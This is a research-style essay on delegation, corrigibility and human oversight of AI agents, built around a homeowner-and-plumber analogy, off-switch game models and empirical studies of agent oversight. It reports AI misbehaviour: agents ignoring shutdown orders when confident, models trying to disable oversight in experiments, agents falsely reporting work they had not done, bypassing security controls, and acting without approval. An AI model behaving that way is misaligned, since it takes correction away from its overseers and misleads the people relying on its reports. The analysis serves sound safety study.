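At λ = 0.6 the managers do better in every row, but at δ = 4 their advantage is less than 0.1%. So when coordination matters greatly, the main reason to decentralise is that centralising gains nothing. If managers care only about their own divisions, centralising reduces the loss by 8% at δ = 1 and by about 5% at δ = 4.

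Headquarters can also be better informed than either manager and still do worse. At λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the reports leave headquarters with about 3% of the original variance in each division's conditions, and each manager with about 23% of the variance in the other's. The managers do better because each knows his own conditions exactly, and at this δ adapting to local conditions matters much more than coordinating.

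The purely helpful agents of the 1999 paper correspond to λ = ½. They have no reason to exaggerate, so in this model autonomy and the other arrangement work equally well for them.

A plumber and an electrician whom the owner pays separately are probably closer to λ = 1. The model implies that the owner should let them decide where their jobs hardly affect each other, and decide for them where coordination matters more, as with the route through the wall. But the model assumes that headquarters knows how to act on a report. An owner who has never seen the inside of a wall may not know which route to choose, even if both men report honestly.

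She could instead give each of them a stake in the other's work, for example by holding back part of both fees until the whole kitchen works. Alonso and colleagues note that a firm that could set λ freely would choose ½. They doubt that this is usually wise, because managers also have to put effort into their own divisions. A plumber whose pay depends as much on the wiring as on the pipes has less reason to do the pipes well.

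## Whether the delegator can hand over all control

Falcone and Castelfranchi write that control "cannot be completely lost and delegation cannot be complete". The owner of the flooded house could hire a builder to coordinate the tradesmen in her place, give him a budget and tell him not to call until the kitchen is finished. She could even make sure that nobody could reach her and that she could not stop the work, although their claim rules this out.

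Trust alone could not support such a strong claim, because a delegator would not need to control a sufficiently trustworthy agent. The claim therefore depends on the other reason, that goals, knowledge and competence are divided between the delegator and the agent.

The claim that a delegator "cannot" hand over all control might mean that doing so is impossible, whatever she is willing to risk; that it is self-defeating, because her goals suffer more than if she had kept some control; or that it is impermissible, even if she would gain by it. The reasons in the 1999 paper best fit the second reading. An agent who doesn't know that the owner plans to sell will probably serve her badly, but she can still hand him all control.

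### Who checks the work

Later in the same paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi list four things a delegator can do with the control of a task, and one of them is to give it up:

| Who checks the repair | What happens |
|---|---|
| The delegator | The owner asks for photographs and a reading from the water meter |
| The agent | The plumber runs the taps for ten minutes and looks for drips |
| A third party | A surveyor inspects the joints before the plasterer closes the wall |
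| Nobody | The plasterer closes the wall and the owner pays the bill |

The list uses "control" narrowly, to mean only finding out whether another action has succeeded, so this only seems to contradict their claim that control cannot be completely lost. An owner who never has the joints checked can still decide whether to hire an electrician, when to sell and what price to accept. She can give up the check on one action and keep the rest of her plan. If she had no plan or goal left, she would have given the house away rather than delegated its repair.

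This makes the paper consistent but its claim much weaker, because a delegator can keep a plan without having oversight. If the owner has no telephone, she can still plan to sell the house, but she can only adapt that plan to whatever the plumber does. The paper's definition of adoption has the same limitation. An agent who adopts a goal holds it only for as long as the delegator does, so if the owner decides to have the house demolished, the plumber has no reason to continue, but he will continue unless somebody tells him.

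Trust affects which of the four arrangements a delegator should choose. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect her to trust some of an agent's capacities more than others, and to take back control only where she doubts the agent. If she trusts the plumber to solder but not to plan the job, she can choose the method herself and leave the soldering to him.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002) argue in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* that more control does not always mean less trust. An owner who inspects every joint shows that she does not fully trust the plumber, but the inspection may make him work more carefully, which gives her more reason to rely on him. If she sends a surveyor to inspect the work, she has to trust the surveyor. The purchasing officers in Punjab paid more when the people who checked their paperwork were obstructive. A delegator therefore has reason to choose the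 controller carefully, and sometimes to have none.

### Help that goes beyond the request

A helpful agent may improve his own part of the plan in a way that damages another part. Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help differ in how much the agent has to know about the delegator's other goals. Suppose the owner asks the plumber to solder a split pipe:

| Level of help | What the plumber does | What he should know about her plans |
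|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Solders the pipe | Nothing more |
| Overhelp | Solders it and adds a shut-off valve | Whether she wants the valve |
| Critical help | Replaces the split length with plastic | Whether anything depends on the pipe being metal |
| Critical overhelp | Fits the plastic and adds the valve | Both of these |
| Hyper-critical help | Caps the pipe because the wiring is wet | How she ranks safety against running water |

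A length of plastic pipe stops the leak as well as solder would. But in some old houses the electrical system is earthed through the metal water pipes, and the plastic breaks that connection. A plumber who can see every joint may still miss this, because earthing is the electrician's work.

The two parties can also disagree about what an action will achieve. The plumber may consider the plastic pipe a permanent repair, while the owner, who knows the house is unheated all winter, expects it to freeze. Or they may disagree about the plumber's role. A plumber on a building site may be right that a cable needs moving, even though moving it is not his job. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that an agent is "entitled" to do something when both parties have common knowledge that the delegator is committed not to oppose it. By that standard, the owner's silent approval of the extra valve would not be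 enough.

They expect most of these conflicts to end quickly, because the agent means well and the delegator usually expects some initiative. That is plausible if the parties can talk, but the plumber can't ask the owner about the freezing winters if she has made herself unreachable.

Even so, the earthing example does not show that the *delegator* must keep control. She probably doesn't know how her house is earthed, so calling the electrician would help more than calling her. When knowledge is distributed, the agent has a reason to stay in touch with whoever knows what it doesn't. The delegator is hard to replace only as a source of what she alone knows, which is mostly her own preferences.

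### The off-switch game

A simple game shows how valuable the delegator's knowledge of her own goals can be. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues considered a robot that is unsure whether a human would benefit from an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so the robot has no interests of its own, like the helpful agents of the 1999 paper.

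Suppose the plumber is considering whether to replace all the old pipes, and the numbers are as follows. The work is worth +10 if the owner means to keep the house, which he thinks has a probability of 0.7. It is worth −20 if she is about to sell, with a probability of 0.3. Doing nothing is worth zero. If he goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If he asks, she approves when the work is good for her and refuses otherwise. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10, or 7. The gain of 6 equals the expected loss that her veto prevents.

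Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is very confident about which, because the human will block the action only if it is bad.

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth

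7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so asking is worthwhile even if her answers are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The threshold is this high because the plumber is so unsure. If he were 95% certain that she meant to keep the house, acting would be worth 8.5 and asking 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so asking would be worthwhile only if she were wrong at most about one time in ten.

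Her error rate also depends on the subject. If the same payoffs depended on whether a hidden joint was sound, she would be guessing from abroad, so *e* would be 0.5. Asking her would then be worth 0.5, and the plumber should act without her. If the payoffs depended on whether she will sell the house, she might be wrong only 2% of the time, perhaps because she misread his message, and asking would be worth 6.74. In this game, therefore, the agent should make the local decision and the delegator should make the decision about her goals, even though both want the same thing and the stakes are identical.

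Waiting may also cause a loss, *c*. Asking is then worthwhile only if *c* is less than 6 − 13e. If each hour of delay causes a loss of 2, the plumber should be willing to wait nearly three hours for an owner who errs 2% of the time, but only about an hour for one who errs 30% of the time. If the pipe is still spraying, even an hour's delay may lose more than the owner's answer could save.

The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and they use a parameter β to measure how error-prone the human is. In their example, a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool should not have the final say. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the child would not know when to press a big red button.

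Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the balance tips under that assumption. Let the agent's belief about the value of the action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

An agent that is twice as uncertain should therefore still wait when the action looks four times as valuable or harmful. But a designer cannot simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no idea which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an agent is difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

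### When each party knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program for the job suits the older version or the newer one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

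| | Program for the older version | Program for the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The assistant can ask "shall I run it?" but cannot describe the program. If it always asks, the delegator does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the program is −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. Her overall average is then 1. If the assistant always runs the program without asking, the average is 0.5.

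The best arrangement is for the assistant to run older programs without asking and ask only about newer ones. It earns +3 or −1 on the older programs. When it asks, she can infer that the program is newer, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. If they could tell each other everything, they would never run the wrong program, and the average would be 2.

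This comes closest to proving the second half of the 1999 claim. Each party knows something the other doesn't, and dividing decisions between the two works better than either complete autonomy or complete deference.

But Garber and colleagues also prove that the claim fails when one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, because that party can then decide alone without any loss. A plumber who knew the owner's plans as well as she does would not need her veto. Handing over all control is therefore self-defeating only while the delegator knows something relevant that the agent does not. She usually knows more about her own goals, but she could tell the agent some of them, and the agent might learn others from her past decisions.

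An agent that believes it has learned the delegator's goals may be wrong. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave describe an AI system that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting your real taste. The agent in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that uncertainty is still necessary for deference when they model the human as a sender of imperfect signals. The agent's confidence therefore determines whether it defers, although only knowledge of the delegator's goals could justify not deferring. A delegator who relies on the agent's uncertainty will lose her veto when she most needs it, which is when the agent is confident and mistaken.

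Freedman and Gleave also show that repetition weakens the result. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds, in which action *a* is worth −1 and action *b* is worth +1. It proposes *a*, and the human tells it to switch off. A robot that maximises her payoff ignores the order and stays on, because it may still find something useful to do in the other 99 rounds. Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, since she can then reject *a* without ending the game. They also doubt that anyone wants a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. An agent that asks only when in doubt would be more useful, provided its doubts are accurate.

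One response is to make the agent's deference independent of its uncertainty. In his reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, Ryan Carey wants a system to obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with deference at the top and the task at the bottom. The advantage is that the agent accepts a veto even when it is sure that the delegator is wrong, but this means it also obeys when she really is wrong.

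Agents that would each wait for approval when working alone may not wait when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues show that two such agents still wait if the effects of their actions simply add up. In several other cases, at least one of them has a reason to act without approval, because the value of its action depends on what the other does. An owner who has tested the plumber and the electrician separately therefore can't be sure that both will call her for approval when they work on the same kitchen.

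### Delegation beyond recall

A space agency could launch a probe that chooses its own targets and has a transmitter but no receiver. The agency would get feedback but couldn't intervene. If the transmitter then failed, the agency would lose the feedback too. So handing over all oversight is possible, and it could be sensible if a receiver weighed too much or if any reply from the agency would arrive too late to matter.

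A person can also give up control through a legal arrangement. In an irrevocable trust, someone transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary, and gives up the right to take it back. Suppose the owner puts the house in such a trust for her daughter and makes the neighbour trustee. If the owner later wants to sell the house and spend the money, the neighbour does not have to comply. The daughter can still take him to court if he neglects the house, so oversight has passed to her and the court. The owner may have given it up on purpose, because she feared that she would one day be tempted to sell.

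In both examples the delegator puts up with the loss of control or accepts it for someone else's benefit. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff described a delegator who gains *because* she cannot intervene. A government wants higher output than normal and can raise it briefly by creating more inflation than people expect. But people know this, so they come to expect high inflation, and the country gets the inflation without the extra output.

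A small version of the model shows how delegation helps. Output, in per cent above normal, equals unexpected inflation plus a random shock with a variance of 4. The public's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between output and a target of 2%. The government appoints a central banker who gives the output gap a weight of *w* instead of 1. Once people have learned what to expect from the banker, average inflation is 2w%, and the public's expected loss is

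4 + 4w² + 4(1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 2% | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 6.9 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0% | 8.0 |

The public does best with a banker who cares less about output than it does but still reacts to shocks. If the government can overrule the banker whenever it likes, people will expect it to do so, inflation will return to 2%, and the gain will disappear. Keeping control would therefore be self-defeating here. The owner faced the same problem on a smaller scale, since she could learn from the plumber's proposals only if he believed her promise not to cut them.

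Defenders of the 1999 claim can reply that none of these delegators gave up all control, because choosing an agent and its mandate is a way of exercising control beforehand. The agency programmed the probe, the owner chose the trustee and wrote the terms of the trust, and the government chose a banker with a particular *w*.

The delegator does choose the agent or the task, and the table shows how much that choice can matter. But counting the choice as control makes it trivial to claim that a delegator must keep some control. Everyone who delegates makes such a choice, so no one could ever lose control in this sense, and the claim would no longer require a delegator to keep any control once the work has begun. People who say that artificial agents need human supervision clearly mean more than that a human must start them.

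Control exercised beforehand has the same weakness as instructions given in advance. It works in Rogoff's model because the only surprise is the size of a shock, and the government knows how each banker would respond to a shock of any size. It works much less well when the surprise is of a kind nobody considered. A delegator who strongly depends on an agent because she can't foresee what it will meet will also struggle to write a mandate that covers everything. She can still bind herself, but she should expect to lose more by it than Rogoff's government did.

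A delegator can give up their own control over an agent while someone else keeps the power to stop it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the mandate, a revocable authority to act for someone, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. For example, a customer may give a mandate to a software agent that a vendor operates. If the customer withdraws the mandate, the agent no longer acts for anybody, but the vendor can still shut it down. Ferreira holds that every agent, even one without a delegator, must have an identifiable owner with an effective power of shutdown, because accountability concerns other people as well as the delegator.

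### The case against fully autonomous AI agents

A delegator who gambles with her own kitchen harms mainly herself. If the agent can harm others, handing over all control may be impermissible even when it would benefit her. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, take this position on AI. They rank systems by how much of a program's operation a machine-learning model determines:

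| What the model determines | What people still control |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the order of steps | Everything |
| Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Which steps to take, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed AI agent products and research and considered how each increase in autonomy affects values such as privacy, safety and accuracy. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They worry most about safety, because steps that seem harmless individually can combine into something harmful, and a system that writes its own code might get round its restrictions. They favour systems that leave people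 some control.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports human oversight when people have a second source of information and time to consult it, though Mitchell and colleagues do not stress these conditions. Someone who saw only the faulty screen would have had little chance of catching the error.

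Their definition is also less clear than the title suggests. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level. A programming assistant that tests its code on an isolated computer, where its user can stop it at any time, would therefore count as fully autonomous by the table but not by the text. A machine that follows one fixed program but has no off switch would rank at the bottom, although nobody could control it. The argument is stronger if it is about constraints and the power to stop the system, because writing code does not by itself remove either.

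Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence, compensate for human irrationality or, as artificial general intelligence, help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that if anyone builds such a system, people should always keep some control over it. This answer doesn't settle whether some of these benefits depend on full autonomy. They also find that assistance, efficiency and relevance can improve as autonomy increases, so they need more support for their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit.

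Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight after receiving strong instructions to pursue a goal, and they think their position should hold indefinitely. But they also say that autonomous weapons that adapt to their surroundings without setting objectives would be an existential threat if nobody oversaw them. This implies that a lack of oversight can be enough to make a system dangerous, regardless of who chose its goals.

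Adewumi and colleagues discuss some objections that bear directly on strong dependence, including that people are a bottleneck and removing them would speed up progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and deprive them of a sense of value. That is a reason to give people something to do, but it doesn't help when they are too slow to do it, as they would be if they had to approve each correction of a falling rod. Their position still holds because they don't require approval at every step and let developers decide what form oversight should take in each use.

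Adewumi and colleagues reject another objection, that an agent which adapts its behaviour to people's goals needs no supervision. They argue that if such an agent can change its goals, somebody must make sure the new ones do not conflict with the old. Falcone and Castelfranchi's collaborative conflicts support a stronger answer, that even an agent whose goals never change can do harm by helping if it doesn't know what else the delegator wants.

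Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sets out conditions under which an AI system can legitimately act on a user's behalf. The user must have authorised the delegation, it must have clear limits, and she must be able to understand and contest what the system did and keep the practical ability to supervise and judge. She must also be able to revoke her authorisation. If this last condition applied to every kind of agent, it would rule out irrevocable trusts and independent central banks, which many people consider legitimate. But courts and legislatures can still enforce the mandates of those agents. An AI system that nobody could stop would have no such check, so the condition is more convincing if it requires that *someone* can intervene.

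A ban on systems that set their own objectives might also exclude too much. Some choices are hard because they involve competing values, neither of which clearly outweighs the other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that an agent can resolve such a choice by adjusting its objectives within limits, which requires less than full autonomy. It adds that this limited autonomy may be very hard to distinguish from full autonomy, and that people may want to reserve some of these choices for themselves even if a machine could make them.

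## Overseeing an agent that knows more than the delegator

A delegator who has good reason to keep some control may be unable to use it. Oversight requires feedback on the task and the power to intervene in time. Whatever makes her depend on the agent tends to weaken one or the other, so the people who most need an autonomous agent are badly placed to supervise one. For example, a homeowner who can't see the pipe gets little feedback on the plumber's work, and if she never learned the trade, she can't interpret the feedback she gets. If she reacts too slowly, her orders arrive after the damage is done. If she lacks the manual skill, she can send the plumber away but can't finish the joint he left open.

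A delegator who knows less than the agent can still provide some oversight, because overseeing a task seldom requires everything needed to do it. Someone who can't cook can tell that soup is too salty, and a property owner can ask for a water meter reading without knowing how to solder a pipe.

### Which oversight survives which gap

The owner can check the result, set limits beforehand, stop the task, answer questions that the agent raises, or appoint an overseer who has the knowledge she lacks. How well each of these works depends on what she is missing:

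| What she lacks | Checking results | Limits set beforehand | Stopping the task | Questions from the agent | Overseer on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local facts | Works if she can see or measure the result from afar | Work for money, time and access | Works if something alerts her | Work well, since the agent supplies the facts | Works, even if he only looks |
| Expertise | Works if the result is easier to judge than the work | Work for money, but technical limits need an expert | She can do it but may not know when | Work for questions about her own goals | Works only if he knows the trade |
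| Speed | Works afterwards, if she can undo mistakes | Work if a device enforces them | Works only if trouble grows slowly or a device does it | Work before and between the fast parts | Works only if he is quick enough |
| Physical skill | Usually works | Work for force, reach and place | Works if a half-finished task is safe | Work between movements | Works, since watching takes less skill than doing |

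A plumber can pump a repaired pipe up to 6 bar and send the owner a picture of the gauge an hour later. If the pressure has held, she can tell without any expertise that the joints are sound now. But the gauge doesn't show whether the copper will last another ten years, so for that she has to rely on the plumber's opinion or pay for someone else's.

Limits work best across the four gaps. The owner can write a limit if she knows what she is unwilling to lose. She doesn't have to foresee what the plumber will find, as she would to write complete instructions. Ibrahim and Li (2026) make a similar case for software agents in *Overlaying Governance*. They think listing every operation an agent may perform is infeasible, so they would restrict the resources it can reach. For example, an agent might have permission to edit proposals but not budgets, or to read an employee's mailbox only from inside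 the company's network.

However, a limit covers only the losses its author thought of. A €900 spending cap does nothing to keep asbestos out of the air. It can also block the right action. If saving the ceiling takes a €1,100 pump and nobody answers the phone to approve the purchase, the ceiling may be ruined.

Stopping the task takes the least knowledge, provided that stopping is safe. A surgeon can't stop while an artery is open, and a plumber who stops after removing the old pipe leaves the house without water. If the process is fast, a device usually has to stop it, as a circuit breaker cuts the current long before anyone could reach the switch.

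An overseer on site has local knowledge that the owner lacks, so she strongly depends on him as well. Using him still helps if his task is smaller than the agent's or his interests are closer to hers. A surveyor who spends an hour inspecting joints has less opportunity to harm her than a plumber who spends two days behind the wall, and the surveyor earns nothing from extra pipe.

The owner of the flooded house has all four gaps, and closing one may not be enough. Her neighbour can look at the repair but doesn't know what a good joint looks like. A retired plumber at the other end of the country does know but can't see the repair. She could put the two of them on a video call so that the neighbour can show it to the plumber.

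### Five ways to intervene

Falcone and Castelfranchi divide the delegator's control into feedback and intervention, and distinguish five kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What changes | The owner and the plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The task ends | She tells him to leave the job |
| Substitution | Whoever intervenes takes over some or all of the work | She orders the new sink herself |
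| Correction | The task itself changes | She asks for a new bathroom supply instead of a patched one |
| Specification or abstraction | The agent gets less room to choose, or more | She insists on copper, or stops insisting on it |
| Repair | The task stays the same, but somebody adds an action that it needs | She has the neighbour close the street valve so that the solder will take |

Strong dependence rules out only some of these. Substitution suits a delegator who depends only weakly on the agent, but the owner can't take over the part she needs the plumber for. She can sensibly correct or specify the task only if she knows something he doesn't, as she does about the sale. Abstraction is easy to overlook, but an owner who finds that her instruction was a mistake may do more good by withdrawing it than by giving another.

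She also has to decide when to receive feedback. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish feedback at set times from feedback tied to phases of the work. Suppose the plumber opens the wall three hours into an eight-hour job and the plasterer closes it two hours later. If the owner calls every three hours, she calls once when the wall has just been opened and again after it is closed. A single call before the plasterer starts would be more useful. But an agent that gets stuck never finishes the phase and so never reports, which is a reason to get feedback at set times as well.

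Checking can also change the work itself, making an agent more reliable or less, as Falcone and Castelfranchi argued in 2002. Let *r* be the probability that the plumber makes a sound joint when nobody checks, *r*′ the probability when the owner does, and *q* the probability that she finds a fault in time to have it put right. Checking reduces the number of bad joints only if

(1 − r′)(1 − q) < 1 − r.

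Suppose a worker gets 90% of joints right when left alone. If he takes more care because the owner will check, and gets 95% right, her checking helps even if she never finds a fault. If her constant calls distract him and he gets only 80% right, she has to find more than half his faults to do better than leaving him alone. An owner without expertise is unlikely to manage that. She also has to trust him to cooperate, since he takes the photographs she uses to check his work.

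### Adjusting autonomy when trust changes

Falcone describes several ways the delegator and the agent can each adjust the agent's freedom during the work. They can change how open the task is, how much and what kind of control the delegator keeps, and how far the delegation rests on an agreement between them. They can also change whether the agent may reopen the negotiation, a freedom Falcone calls "meta-autonomy".

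A delegator typically adjusts the agent's autonomy after a crisis of trust. If a joint that the plumber has just remade starts to leak, the owner may demand a photograph of every other joint. The plumber can hand decisions back to the owner or, if he thinks she trusts him too little, ask to decide for himself how to do the remaining pipes.

Developers of AI agents can make similar adjustments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable consequence of growing capability. Strong dependence may set a minimum for the agent's discretion, but the developer chooses whether to grant more.

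Adjustment works only if the delegator's trust falls when the agent does badly. An owner who can't tell a good pipe joint from a bad one will react to the faults she notices. She may lose confidence in a plumber who leaves a dirty floor and sound pipes, and keep it in one who leaves a clean floor and faulty pipes.

### The skill that monitoring requires

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a slower way in which oversight decays. Designers of automated industrial plants keep human operators on to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skills and a feel for how the process behaves, and operators who only watch lose both. Even a motivated operator can't keep useful attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The designer also asks the operator to check that the automatic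 system is doing the job properly, even though the system was installed because it does the job better than the operator.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise on a real failure.

Weak dependence can become strong if the delegator stops practising the task. Suppose an owner who can mend a pipe with probability 0.93 always hires a plumber because he is quicker, and her chance of success falls by a tenth each year. After eleven years it is about 0.29. This is below the 0.3 threshold used earlier, so she now lacks the power to mend the pipe under Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition. She has also lost much of her ability to judge the plumber's work, which an owner who never learned the trade would not have had to begin with.

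Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have the same effect. If agents take over routine work, people will handle only difficult cases and failures, without the experience that routine work would have given them. Junior staff may never gain that experience. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI agent could have done, and giving junior staff tasks just beyond their current skill. The organisation would give up some efficiency to keep people who can judge the work.

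There are already complaints of this kind, but they are anecdotal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One felt that AI made work faster but that their programming skills were getting rusty.

### When a human check makes the result worse

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI system to people alone and AI systems alone. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve the result when people were better at the task than the AI system, and to worsen it when the AI system was better.

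For example, suppose an AI system diagnoses leaks from the sound of the pipes, and the owner reviews each diagnosis. She rejects 40% of its wrong diagnoses and 5% of its correct ones. She replaces each diagnosis she rejects with her own, which is right 60% of the time.

| The system alone is right | After the owner's review |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 83.2% of the time |
| 95% of the time | 94.3% of the time |

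The same reviewer improves the weaker system but makes the stronger one slightly worse. A delegator who strongly depends on an agent's expertise will usually have the stronger one. She would do better to send the diagnoses she doubts to a second expert. If that expert is right 95% of the time even on these cases, final accuracy rises to about 97%.

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and the middle of 2023, before people widely used AI agents for long tasks. Many of them also concerned judgements that both the person and the system could make, so the experiments are poor evidence about things only the delegator knows, such as whether she plans to sell the house. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most oversight research as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

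### What users notice

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 participants each completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that still passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. The researchers recorded whether participants found the defects, where they looked, what they clicked and their heart activity.

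Participants easily identified faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects, yet remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that produced no evidence of the defect, and others misread the evidence they had. The experiment was small and covered only programming, but Dissanayake and colleagues measured both what people caught and how attentive they felt, and found that the two did not match. In the earlier interviews, one user described relaxing once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Relaxing is a reasonable response to repeated success, but it leaves the user unprepared for a failure that looks like a success.

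Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures in ordinary use. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. It identified 4,367 such posts, which described 6,623 failures of 23 kinds. The most common were these:

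| Failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions that the agent had not taken | 10.3% |

False reports are especially troublesome for a delegator who relies on the agent to tell her how the work is going. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, though it had said it had. Users also complained more than three times as often about agents taking serious steps without asking as about agents asking needlessly. This doesn't show how often either happens, since people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question.

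Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each was. Across the 23 kinds, users generally expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. They rated bypassing security controls among the most serious. Five of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it, as far as they knew.

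These are expectations, not measurements of what people would catch, and users may rate a failure as serious partly because they think they would miss it. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. But people don't post on Reddit about failures they never noticed, or know that they experienced them, so experience may make people too optimistic.

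Their memories were also unreliable. When asked at the start to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Of the 16 people who later rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had encountered it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A delegator who adjusts an agent's autonomy based on what she remembers is relying on an incomplete record.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

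Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

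Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder saw a smaller change in the same data, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the data, because interruptions rose by four fifths but even experienced users let about ten out of eleven turns finish uninterrupted.

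The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Users interrupted most often (32% of the time) to supply missing technical context or corrections.

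Falcone's theory would predict this kind of exchange, in which both parties adjust the agent's freedom. But an agent can ask only about doubts it has noticed, and a silent defect may come from a step it had no doubts about. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it used Claude to classify much of the data. It concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, which suits a developer. The conclusion may be right, but the figures cannot establish it, because they measure how often users interrupted and not how many faults they missed. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, and the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving each step. Anthropic itself warns that software is unusually easy to test. Users may not be able to supervise in this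 way where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it, as it often does for a delegator who depends on an expert.

Separate data on customers who build their own agents with Claude suggest that people oversee agents less on harder tasks. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

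Showing users more of what an agent does is not a complete remedy. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites Fernandes and colleagues' finding that long reasoning traces can impair users' performance and their ability to judge it. It adds that most oversight tools assume users have time to inspect an agent's work carefully, whereas agents often leave people idle for short, unpredictable periods. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users must also pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether its steps are safe, and anticipating the consequences.

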